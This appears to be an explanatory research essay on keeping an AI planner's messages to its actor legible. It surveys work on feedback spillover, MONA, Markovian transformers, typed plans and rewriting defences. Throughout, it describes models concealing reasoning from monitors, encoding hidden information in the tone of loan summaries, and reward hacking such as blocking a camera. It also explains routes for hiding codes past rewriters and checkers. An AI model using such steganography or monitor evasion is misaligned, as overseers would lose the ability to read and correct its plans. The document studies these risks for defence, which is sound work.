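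A robot can write its plan in words and still pass other information from planner to actor. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot whose model writes its next subtask before it moves. The part that produces the movements reads the model's internal state for all the images and language, including the written subtask. Across six tasks, the version trained to write subtasks succeeded 28.0% of the time with the learning signal cut and 24.7% with it intact. Without subtask training, the rates were 26.0% and 17.3%. These percentages are consistent with 150 trials per version, in which case the first gap would be five trials. The success rates measure skill and don't show how much information besides the written subtask reached the arms.

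### A language channel that learns by counting

Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, tries to eliminate gradients between language and perception. In small simulated worlds, a fixed script stands in for a language model as the planner. It suggests a position to visit and names the object there. The actor turns each view from its own camera into one of 64 symbols and has to learn which words go with which symbols.

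One option is to let naming errors flow back into the symbol layer through Gumbel-softmax. Fang tried six versions with five runs each. The plain version ended up using about two of the 64 symbols. Four versions with safeguards against this collapse kept 4 to 17 symbols in use but named objects correctly at most 9.2% of the time, where chance was 2.8%. A frozen symbol layer kept all 64 in use and named about 50% of objects correctly. Fang concludes that no tuning can fix the problem and that language gradients cannot safely enter a discrete layer. Six settings in a toy world, with a teacher whose labels were right only 70% of the time, are weak evidence for such a general claim.

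In Fang's own design, a fixed random projection picks the symbol for each view, and a stop-gradient keeps language errors away from the projection and everything before it. Words attach to symbols through a table of counts. Whenever the camera view yields symbol s while the planner writes label y, the table adds one to the entry for that pair:

B[s][y] ← B[s][y] + 1.

To name a symbol, the system looks up the label with the highest count. When one symbol accumulates different labels, a clustering procedure splits it into finer symbols. The system was tested in 32 runs across three image encoders and two simulated environments. No symbol layer collapsed, and the table returned the right label in 79% to 100% of look-ups. In a test with 36 objects, accuracy was 97.2% with splitting and 22.2% without it.

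A count table is useful for oversight because a person can open it and see what each word has come to stand for. But it records words however the planner uses them. If a planner always wrote "blue" for red cubes, the table would record that meaning and the actor would act on it. Fang's scripted planner never learns, so the experiments don't test whether a planner trained by reward would start to use words this way.

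The planner can also influence what the actor learns without any gradient, since its suggestions determine where the actor goes and what it sees. In Fang's 15 pairs of runs, the actor's predictions were 1.2 percentage points better with guided exploration, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.277). Both kinds of exploration covered nearly the whole grid, which left little room for a difference.

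### How reward reaches the plan

Let x be the request, z the plan and y the output that follows it. The system writes the plan with probability π(z|x) and the output with probability π(y|x,z). The output earns a task reward T(y) and a penalty P(y), which is zero or negative. Training raises the average of T + P. Because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient of this average is

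E[(T + P)(∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x,z))],

where E stands for the average over requests, plans and outputs. This is the policy gradient. It contains no derivative of T or P and no derivative through the sampling step. The training program needs only the final score, by which it multiplies the gradient of the plan's log-probability. If a hidden code helps the actor, T goes up and the planner becomes more likely to use the code, whether or not there is a stop-gradient between them.

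Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

- T ∇log π(z|x), by which the task reward changes the plan;
- T ∇log π(y|x,z), by which the task reward changes the output;
- P ∇log π(z|x), by which the penalty changes the plan;
- P ∇log π(y|x,z), by which the penalty changes the output.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. They proposed penalising only the output, using a monitor that never sees the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that the reasoning can still become misleading. It calls this effect feedback spillover and traces it to two mechanisms.

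Conditional spillover comes from the term P ∇log π(z|x). Suppose the laundry robot sends its owner a short report after each wash, and the designers penalise reports that mention bleach. Some plans mention bleach and others don't, but all lead to a clean shirt and a task reward of 1. If 80% of reports mention bleach when the plan does and 10% when it doesn't, a penalty of 1 for each report that mentions it gives average rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. Training then favours plans that don't mention bleach, although the designers never scored plans for mentioning it.

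Parametric spillover comes from the term P ∇log π(y|x,z) when the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output. The penalty changes those parameters to make outputs look safe, and the change can affect everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

The remedy for conditional spillover is reward targeting, which deletes the penalty from the plan's part of the gradient. In the bleach example, both kinds of plan would then earn 1. To stop parametric spillover, Drori and colleagues give the reasoning and the output separate weights. They call this Mind and Face, after a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo that first went by the name "Shoggoth and Face". With θ for the weights behind the plan and φ for those behind the output, the two remedies together give

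∇θ: E[T ∇log πθ(z|x)] and ∇φ: E[(T + P) ∇log πφ(y|x,z)].

A planner and an actor with separate weights already have the Mind and Face split, so only reward targeting needs to be added. Even with both, the penalty still affects the planner indirectly, because a plan's task reward depends on how the actor responds to it, and the penalty has helped shape that response. If the penalised actor starts to mishandle plans that mention bleach, those plans earn less task reward and the planner learns to stop writing them.

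### Three tests of spillover

The tests used small Qwen models, with ten runs per condition. A monitor also scored the reasoning, but training did not use its scores.

In the first test, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking program. The researchers had changed the correct answer at random, so the only reliable way to pass was to read it in the program's code. They penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in other runs, outputs that a language-model judge took to be about reading the code. Under either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the right answer but mentioned its source less often in its reasoning. The two remedies together removed this effect and kept the training reward high.

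In an earlier version of this test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model passed 82.6% of the time after 10,000 episodes with the judge's penalty, compared with 93.8% without a penalty. In one run of 40,000 episodes, it passed 87% of the time, and the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell to 0.05. Mind and Face made training runs about 30% longer in the same setting. The researchers say it would at most double the usual computation, and suggest that a smaller model for the output could reduce this.

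The second test asked Qwen-14B to differentiate polynomials of degree four to eight and factor the result. The researchers penalised outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative, and the derivative disappeared from the reasoning too. With both remedies, most of it came back in the reasoning at the same training reward. The researchers accept that this spillover isn't concealment. The derivative can be factored by a method that never writes it out in full, so the model may simply have changed its method.

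In the third test, Qwen3-4B received questions with randomly chosen answers and a hint that revealed the answer, for example as a professor's opinion. The model could score well only by using the hint, and a judge penalised outputs that mentioned it. The reasoning soon mentioned the hint much less often, while the answers still came from it. Either remedy alone kept the mentions visible to the monitor but reduced the training reward. Using both kept mentions about as frequent as they were without a penalty, but reduced the training reward to almost zero. Because that reward combines the task score and the penalty, a value near zero could come from wrong answers or from right answers that still incurred the penalty, depending on how the two were scaled.

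The abstract of Drori and colleagues' paper claims that both monitorability and task performance improved, which is true of two of the three tests. None of the models invented a hidden code. They left steps out or wrote that they had used one method when they had used another, which was possible because they didn't need to write those steps down to get the answer. Earlier experiments had found little concealment where a model could finish the task only by reasoning in text. Similarly, when the planner's message is the actor's only source of information, the pair would lose its reward if the planner simply left that information out. To conceal it and still earn the reward, the planner would have to send it in some other form.

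### Approval in place of results

Reward targeting still lets the task reward act on the plan, so a code that helps the actor still pays. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that reward as well. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … + r_T],

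the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later ones. MONA maximises only rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ. The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer looks ahead, but training never reports back to the planner how things turned out. A laundry planner would earn its reward when it wrote "pick up the shirt", according to how sensible the order looked, and a clean shirt two minutes later would add nothing.

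Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives, using a diagram with an arrow from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward it is trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they stop at the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The planner can still gain by writing something that wins undeserved approval, but not by preparing a trick for the actor to complete.

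### The loan task

The experiment most similar to a planner-actor setup uses invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each gives the applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, occupation, education and nationality. The researchers labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then assigned each applicant one of two nationalities according to the label. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time.

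A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the application and writes a summary of the relevant factors. In a second step, the same model sees only the summary and answers "accept" or "reject". The summary is the message, and the original application never reaches the decision step. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash reads each summary and imposes a penalty of up to 1 if it mentions or alludes to nationality. The decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Without nationality, the best possible average is

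0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and five runs of each. The only difference was whether the reward for the decision also affected the summary. Both kinds of agent kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 on their decisions. The ordinary agents scored well above that, which should be impossible without information about nationality. To confirm the cause, the researchers switched the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

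The ordinary agents had conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. When two applicants differed only in nationality, their summaries gave the same facts but described one applicant's more doubtfully. Other researchers have since used the task to test whether rewriting removes such a signal.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a frozen decision model that had not trained with the agent. Early in ordinary training, this model did nearly as well as the agent's own decision step, so the summaries were relying on how any such model responds to a gloomy text. Later in the same run, the agent's own decisions became better than the frozen model's, which got worse. By then, the summaries followed a convention that only the agent's decision step had fully learned.

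The researchers once accidentally ran the experiment with the monitor's sign reversed, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agents still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Whatever the reason, the penalty didn't produce the code, and the task reward was enough to reinforce it. Reward targeting would therefore not have prevented it, as the following comparison shows.

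| Training method | Reward that acts on the plan | Can training on the output change the planner's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared weights | Task reward and output penalty | Yes |
| Mind and Face | Task reward and output penalty | No |
| Reward targeting | Task reward | Yes |
| Mind and Face with reward targeting | Task reward | No |
| MONA in the loan task | Approval of the summary | Yes |

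In the last row, the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions, so training on decisions could have changed the summaries through the shared weights. The test with switched nationalities found no evidence of this. Using separate weights would also block that route.

### What approval may depend on, and what it costs

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen decision model and used the outcome of its decision as the approval. The planner again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which again determined the decisions. As in the caption experiments, freezing the actor did not protect the message.

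Results can also affect the reward in less obvious ways. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid accordingly, and the overseer would then reward the code without knowing it existed. They think the overseer should usually predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next.

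The drawback is that the planner can't learn anything the overseer fails to foresee. If the laundry actor dropped shirts whenever an order named two garments, a planner trained on results would soon stop writing such orders. With MONA, somebody would have to notice the problem and change the approval. The researchers' own example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that MONA would have been unlikely to find, since expert players at first took it for a mistake and later admired it.

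How much performance is lost depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval of a step equals its true future value under the best possible strategy, MONA finds an optimal strategy, and if it equals the value under an expert's strategy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In a programming experiment where the model wrote test cases and then code to pass them, MONA earned less training reward than ordinary training but produced code that did better on independent tests. The ordinary agent had learned to write trivial test cases.

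Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak to justify the loss. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They also warned that anyone who trains a system against a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning must be willing to tolerate encoded reasoning.

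An overseer who can judge every step well is expensive, so a practical version would need a learned model of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests one in a simple grid game from the original MONA paper. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data released with the original paper, ordinarily trained agents cheated in 91.5% of cases, while MONA agents with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom gets a box into the hole has had little chance to discover the trick, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence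 that learned approval is safe.

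## Limiting what the actor can see and touch

A planner trained on approval may write sensible orders that make no difference, because the actor can work out what to do without them. If the laundry robot's actor also receives the request "Wash my shirt" and can see a shirt on the floor, it may pick up the shirt whatever the planner writes. The log then matches the robot's behaviour by coincidence, and may stop matching in the first unusual case. Some designers therefore hold that the message carries the plan only if the actor can't work out the task on its own or receive it by another route.

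### Answering without the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a single language model. The model reads a question, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then predicts the answer from the reasoning alone, with the question removed. The same network acts as planner while it writes and as actor while it answers. The researchers call the model Markovian because, as in a Markov chain, the past affects what comes next only through the current state, which here is the text.

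Let q be the question, m the text and a the correct answer. The reward for writing m is

R = ln π(a|m) − ln π₀(a|m₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and m₀ is the text that the frozen copy writes for the same question. If the correct answer has probability 0.6 given the new text and 0.2 given the frozen copy's text, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Since the same parameters write the text and read it, the gradient has two terms:

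E[R ∇ln π(m|q) + ∇ln π(a|m)].

The first term makes useful texts more likely. The second makes the model better at reading the texts it writes. This is joint training, so a private code could form here as it did in the button game.

To keep the text in ordinary language, the researchers subtract a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln π(m|q) − ln π₀(m|q) over the texts that the trained model writes. If the model comes to write only a kind of text that the frozen copy would produce one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9, and the penalty is 0.69. Doubling the probability of the correct answer adds ln 2, also 0.69, to the reward, which would only just offset the penalty (ignoring a rescaling of the rewards within each batch of examples). The frozen copy would produce gibberish far less often than one time in a thousand, so the penalty works well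 against it.

The penalty is much less effective against a code made of ordinary choices. If the frozen copy uses a cheerful and a gloomy tone equally often, a model that picks the tone to signal one bit incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. The agents in the loan task used such a code.

The version that Viteri and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 reports results mainly for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The tests include school mathematics problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP), multiple-choice questions on science (ARC-Challenge) and from exams in many subjects (MMLU), and sums of fifteen numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows how many more percentage points the Markovian model lost than the unrestricted one when the researchers corrupted the text.

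| Task | Before training | Text alone | Text and question | Extra loss from corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 11.2 |
| Sums | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.5 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 8.9 |

On average, the model lost between three and four points when it answered without the question. Nearly all of that loss comes from GSM8K and MMLU, where it lost about 6 and 13 points. The differences on the other three tasks could be due to chance. The loss also depends on the model. With the same method, Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the sums.

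For example, when asked to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model used up its 150 tokens on general advice about addition. The trained model wrote out the running totals and gave the correct answer, 761, before trailing off in a remark about how to solve the problem.

### What the corrupted text shows

The researchers corrupted between 20% and 100% of the text by deleting tokens at random, replacing digits or other characters, or cutting off the beginning or the end. They also ran the test on Wikipedia articles, where the model had to write 50 tokens about a passage and then predict how the article continued. There, the Markovian model's extra loss in log probability grew from 0.235 at the mildest corruption to 0.981 at the most severe.

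Some of this extra loss follows from the design, because an actor that can't see the question has only the damaged text to work from, whereas the unrestricted model can reread the question. But it didn't always do so. On the sums, replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, even though the unrestricted model could still see the numbers. An actor with access to the task therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the message.

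So removing the question makes the actor need the text, but it doesn't ensure that the text is readable. In the button game and the loan task, the actor also depended entirely on the message, and training could still produce a code.

The length limit doesn't rule out a code either. The short text, which Viteri and colleagues describe as a bandwidth bottleneck, can be 50 tokens long on ARC-Challenge, where the model has to convey the answer to a multiple-choice question. Two bits are enough to identify one of four options, while 50 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 can hold up to about 850 bits.

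The researchers' main evidence that the texts are readable comes from other models. While Llama trained on GSM8K, they gave its texts to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and weaker GPT-2. All three got better at predicting the right answers as Llama improved. The researchers argue that GPT-2 is too small to decode a sophisticated code. These results are good evidence that the texts contained useful ordinary language. But a text that states the answer outright would help every reader, whatever else it conveyed to Llama. The researchers also haven't yet tested the texts on people.

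They also accept that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and write plausible reasoning afterwards. That matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the model thinks, but less to the reader of a planner's log, who mainly wants to know what the planner ordered.

### What a robot can do without seeing

A robot's actor has to know where the shirt and the gripper are, so the designer has to decide what else to withhold.

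Robotics researchers have withheld information from actors for years, mostly so that one actor could serve many tasks. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) gives the planner full information and hides task-specific information from the actor. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two actors for a simulated ant that has to deal with a box. One senses only the ant's body, and the other also knows where the box is. Hiding more tends to produce general skills such as walking, while an actor that knows about the box can learn to handle boxes. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a trade-off between expressivity and transferability, and proposes learning from data what to hide instead of relying on the designer's intuition. The planners in these papers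 send lists of numbers, so the results concern skill and don't show whether a person could read the messages.

With cameras, the strictest option is to redraw the image before the actor sees it. *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) uses a segmentation model, which finds the outline of a named object in an image, to outline the gripper and the target object. It then fills each shape with a fixed colour and paints everything else black. The actor gets the shapes and positions of the two objects but no information about colour, texture or background. It would not see a mark that the planner had left elsewhere in the room, such as a changed display on the washing machine. It would not see the chair between the robot and the shirt either, so it could hit the chair while following its order.

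In that system, a fixed template turns the task description into the names of the objects to outline. A designer could take the names from the planner's written order instead. An order to pick up the shirt would then reveal the shirt to the actor, and anyone who read the log would know roughly what the actor could see.

*PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner choose what the actor sees. The planner lists points on the camera image, and the program blacks out everything except a small square around each point. It also draws a line for the gripper to follow. In 535 trials on real robots, this made two kinds of actor succeed 2 to 3.5 times as often. A third, trained only in simulation, succeeded 41.4 times as often, so its success rate without help was at most 2.4%.

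*PEEK* removes one path other than text by hiding most of the room from the actor, but it adds another by letting the planner choose what the actor sees. The planner's examples give coordinates to two decimal places, which allows about 10,000 positions. Each point can therefore carry up to 13 bits, more than it takes to choose one of 500 written orders. A person could check the points by drawing them on the image, but a log of the words alone would not include them.

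The actor can also learn for itself what to ignore. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *See Less, Specify More*, give each small region of the image a weight m between 0 and 1, and train the actor to complete the task while keeping the average weight near a set budget. The program multiplies the region's features z by the weight, but with a floor:

ẑ = (γ + (1 − γ)m)z.

Even when m is 0, the features remain at γ times their original strength. If γ were 0.1, the next layer could recover them by multiplying by ten. The weights therefore encourage the actor to rely on less of the image but don't hide any of it. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) also gives its actor the full image, along with outlines that mark the important objects.

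Wu and colleagues' method raised the average subtask success rate from 54.2% to 79.0% across eight tasks on real robots. So restricting the view doesn't have to make a robot perform worse, and it may help by removing distractions. But the actor also received more detailed instructions than the system it was compared with, just as the actor in *PEEK* received a path to follow, so these gains can't be credited to the restricted view alone. The gains were also uneven. In simulation tests that moved objects to new positions, success rose from 19.0% to about 63% on one set of tasks and from 53.0% to at most 55.0% on another.

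Wu and colleagues also found that their actor did better with the user's original request and the current instruction than with the instruction alone, which is a reason not to withhold the request. Because the request comes from the user, passing it on unchanged doesn't give the planner a hidden route to the actor, but it does let the actor guess what the job is. A designer who withholds the request could have the planner copy whatever the actor needs into each instruction, which makes the instructions longer but keeps the information in the log.

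Commands that take less time to carry out also reduce the information the actor needs. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), the planner receives the task, the camera images and a record of earlier steps, and must reply with a single command that the robot can carry out within ten seconds. To lift a shirt, for example, the actor needs little information about the overall task.

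### Separate contexts, memories and files

In software, the designer controls nearly everything the actor receives. For each order, the designer can start the actor in a fresh context that contains its standing instructions and the planner's message, but not the conversation in which the planner worked out the plan.

If one language model is both planner and actor, the program has to discard the model's cache and process the planner's message again from its characters. The cache holds numbers for each token, and the numbers for the message depend on everything the model read before writing it. Removing the request but keeping the cached message would therefore pass traces of the request to the actor.

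Messages can also hide information in their characters, because computers can encode identical-looking letters in more than one way and some characters don't show on the screen. A message with 20 places where either of two identical-looking forms would work could carry 20 bits that no reader would notice. A short program can convert every message to one standard form before the actor reads it. This takes almost no computation, but the planner could still hide information in its choice of words.

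Silences can go into the log as well, if the laundry planner has to write "continue" whenever it lets the last order run.

Memory and files are harder to separate, since agents often need to share their work. A cautious design gives each module its own storage and lets files pass only through a store that records every transfer. Agents kept in separate environments may still be able to communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages over an unauthorised shared board.

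### Plans that a program can check

A designer can also replace free English with a small formal language. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does this for software agents that read email, make bookings and handle bank accounts. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then inspects the plan, and an interpreter carries it out exactly as written.

The language allows six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking an isolated language model to interpret some text, showing something to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. The isolated model receives only the prompt and data for its own step and can't use tools. Plans can't do arithmetic or define new functions, so the checker can tell from the plan's text alone which earlier results each step depends on. If any check fails, the agent abandons the request,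 and the planner doesn't get a second attempt.

The interpreter solves part of the fidelity problem. Like the solver program for planning problems, it can't drift, so when a step calls the tool for starting the washing machine, the interpreter always runs that tool. It also can't react to a synonym or a gloomy tone.

The checker also attaches two labels to every value. One records how confidential the value is (C) and the other how trustworthy (I). Information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

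C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

Private data can go only to places cleared to receive it, and an action that requires trustworthy input can't use data from a doubtful source. A result based on several values takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trustworthiness among them.

Suppose a laundry plan reads washing instructions from a web page, asks the isolated model to extract the temperature and starts the machine at that temperature. The web page is untrusted, so the extracted number is too. If the machine accepts only trusted input, the checker rejects the plan. It would also reject a plan that used a fixed temperature but made starting the machine depend on the page's content, because the decision to start also carries information from the page. The checker may therefore reject plans that the user wanted.

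Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In the 949 attack runs, text returned by the tools contained malicious instructions. They also split the tasks into series of requests to see whether the agent could reuse earlier results. GPT-5.4 nano served as both the planner and the isolated model. In the table, utility is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. "Hidden tools" means the planner doesn't see descriptions of the installed tools. It has to plan with invented ones, which another step tries to match to real tools.

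| Version of SPA | Utility, single request | Attacks that succeeded | Utility, several requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed plans | 53.0 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Typed plans with label checks | 29.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 0.2 |
| Hidden tools | 14.1 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Hidden tools with label checks | 6.7 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The label checks reduced utility by nearly half. With single requests, they stopped about 53% of runs before execution, usually because a plan used the output of an untrusted tool in an action that required trusted input. They prevented four successful attacks out of 949. Hiding the tools reduced utility even more, because about three quarters of those runs failed when the agent couldn't match an invented tool to a real one. Girrens and Wang suggest that finer labels, or an explicit way to approve a value after checking it, could recover some of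 the lost utility.

A designer who only wants a readable plan could leave out the label checks and keep the typed language. It is unclear how much the language itself hurts performance, because every version in the comparison uses it. Even without label checks, about 19% of single-request runs never reached execution.

Isolating memory reduced utility much less. SPA's planner can refer to a stored result in later plans by describing its contents, but it doesn't see the result itself. When Girrens and Wang let the planner see stored results, utility on series of requests rose only from 62.5% to 65.9%. The effect varied widely between types of task. Utility rose from 56.2% to 81.3% on banking tasks and fell from 70.0% to 50.0% on travel tasks, though there were only 20 travel tasks.

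These tests concern attackers who plant instructions in web pages and emails. Girrens and Wang assume that the user's request is honest and don't try to defend against a misaligned planner. They also exclude side channels below the trusted software, such as those in the hardware. A misaligned planner could still pass a secret through SPA, because several fields accept free text. The most useful field would be the prompt for the isolated model, a language model that can respond to the prompt's wording. The checker confirms that the prompt is a string but can't detect whether its wording has a second purpose. All four successful attacks on single requests also went through this model, which had read the malicious text and produced values that the plan then used. They led to three unauthorised transfers and a changed password.

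The planner also describes the purpose and meaning of each result it stores, and reads those descriptions when it handles later requests, so it could use them to leave notes for itself. Replacing both kinds of free text with fixed menus would narrow these routes, but the agent could then handle only requests that the menus' designer had foreseen.

A robot would lose more from this design than an office agent would. SPA's planner gets no feedback while its plan runs, so the plan must include a branch for every problem it is meant to handle, such as a dropped shirt. The laundry planner, by contrast, checks the scene again every five seconds. It could write each new order in a typed language, but a neural network would still turn "pick up, shirt" into movements, and checking the order's form can't show that the network picks up the shirt.

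## Rewriting the text before the actor reads it

Girrens and Wang's checker can't detect a code in the wording of a free-text field. A designer who wants the planner to write ordinary English can put a third model, the rewriter, between planner and actor. The rewriter reads each message and writes a new one with the same content, and the actor sees only the new version. If the laundry planner chose one synonym over another as a signal, the actor gets whichever synonym the rewriter uses. Supporters of this measure hope that the rewriter will keep the meaning of each message but change the wording enough to break a code, even one that nobody has discovered.

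### What each kind of rewriter keeps

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, carried out the founding test of this idea and compared several ways to rewrite a text. Designers of agents use others. Suppose the laundry planner writes, "Gently pick up the white shirt by the door, since it has a coffee stain. It looks like rain." The main kinds of rewriter would treat this message differently:

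- A paraphrase changes the wording and layout but keeps all the information, including the rain.
- For a context-aware paraphrase, the rewriter also sees the task and keeps only what is relevant to it. The rain goes, and the stain probably stays.
- A summary keeps the main points in fewer words, perhaps "Pick up the white shirt." The rewriter decides what counts as a main point, so "gently" may disappear.
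- Regeneration from a hint keeps only the planner's conclusion. The rewriter learns that the white shirt comes first and works out the rest of the message from the task.
- Conversion to a fixed format keeps the values that fit a form, such as the action "pick up" and the object "white shirt".

All five pass on the planner's choice of the white shirt over another, because that choice is part of the text's meaning. The swapped code from the button game could also survive a perfect paraphrase, since "press the blue button" is a correct rewording of "push blue". In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, acknowledges that a model could give words secret second meanings in this way, but thinks a sophisticated code of that type would be hard to stumble on.

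A fixed format may be the safest of the five, depending on what its fields can contain. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a system with one agent that reads untrusted text and another that can act. Only integers, yes-or-no values and a few similar types pass between them. Malicious commands don't reach the second agent because these types can't contain them. However, an integer can still carry a code, which can be any length if the integer's size is unlimited. Tighter restrictions on the fields also give the actor less information, and *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such formats often make agents less useful or force designers to build a special workflow for each task.

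### Too weak to read the code, able enough to keep the content

Roger and Greenblatt argue that the rewriter should be too weak to read the hidden information. A rewriter that understood the code might carry it over because it treated the code as part of the content, or deliberately if it shared the planner's aims. A copy of the planner would be the most able rewriter but also the most likely to collude. Redwood Research describes the same dilemma and adds that a weak rewriter may miss important things.

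The plan therefore relies on rewriting being easier than planning. That is often true, since a person can reword a proof without being able to find it. But Roger and Greenblatt identify two situations in which a weaker model fails. Sometimes it understands the text but can't produce an alternative. If the message contains a large prime number for use in encryption, the rewriter may suspect that the planner chose that prime for a reason and still be unable to find another. In other cases it doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it can change. The order of two lines in a computer program might or might not matter, and a rewriter that can't tell will keep the original order.

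A rewriter that copies values exactly can let through a lot of information. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the example of a 20-digit number with no clear origin, which a strong rewriter could replace with a different random one. Copying the original number would let through up to log₂(10²⁰), or about 66 bits. But if it were a real account number, replacing it would ruin the message.

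These failures become more common as planners become more capable than the models trusted to rewrite their text. The planner's messages get harder to understand, but the rewriter must stay too weak to take part in a code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn to pass hidden messages far more easily than to reason in hidden form, which suggests that the limit on the rewriter's capability may be low. Roger and Greenblatt's partial remedy is to penalise planners for text that is hard to rewrite. A planner would have to use standard examples, for instance, or take its prime numbers from a common library. This makes rewriting easier but gives the planner fewer ways to do its job.

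### The test of 2023

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a hidden code could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2,000 examples to hide an intermediate result in its phrasing and then use it. The model's answers matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly.

In their test of rewriting, an encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer. A rewriter rewords the answer, and a decoder that knows the encoder's method tries to recover the bits. A judge compares both the original and the reworded answer with reference answers from an older model, because a rewriter could destroy any code by producing bad text. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them. The questions came from AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday requests, and AQUA-RAT, a set of math problems.

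The researchers built six codes instead of waiting for a model to develop one. Two adapted watermarking, which slightly changes a model's choice of words so that a program can later recognise its text. The other four relied on instructions to the model. Some of the codes used programs and shared settings that a language model could not easily reproduce by itself, so the researchers expected the results to overstate what models of the time could hide.

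They measured how many bits got through by counting f, the share of n-bit strings that the decoder recovered whole. Their estimate of the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The decoder starts with n bits of uncertainty, and the last two terms are the uncertainty that remains after it has given its answer. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit string 5% of the time, then

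C = 30 − 0.05 × 4.32 − 0.95 × 30.07 ≈ 1.2 bits.

The formula gives about 0.3 less than 30 × 5% = 1.5 because a person who sees the decoder's answer doesn't know whether the decoder worked that time.

The formula treats any string with a mistake as completely scrambled, so it can miss partial leaks. A decoder that always got the same 15 bits right and guessed the other 15 would recover the whole string about once in 33,000 attempts. The formula would put the capacity near zero, even though 15 bits got through each time. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, one of which counts each bit separately, and reached the same conclusions.

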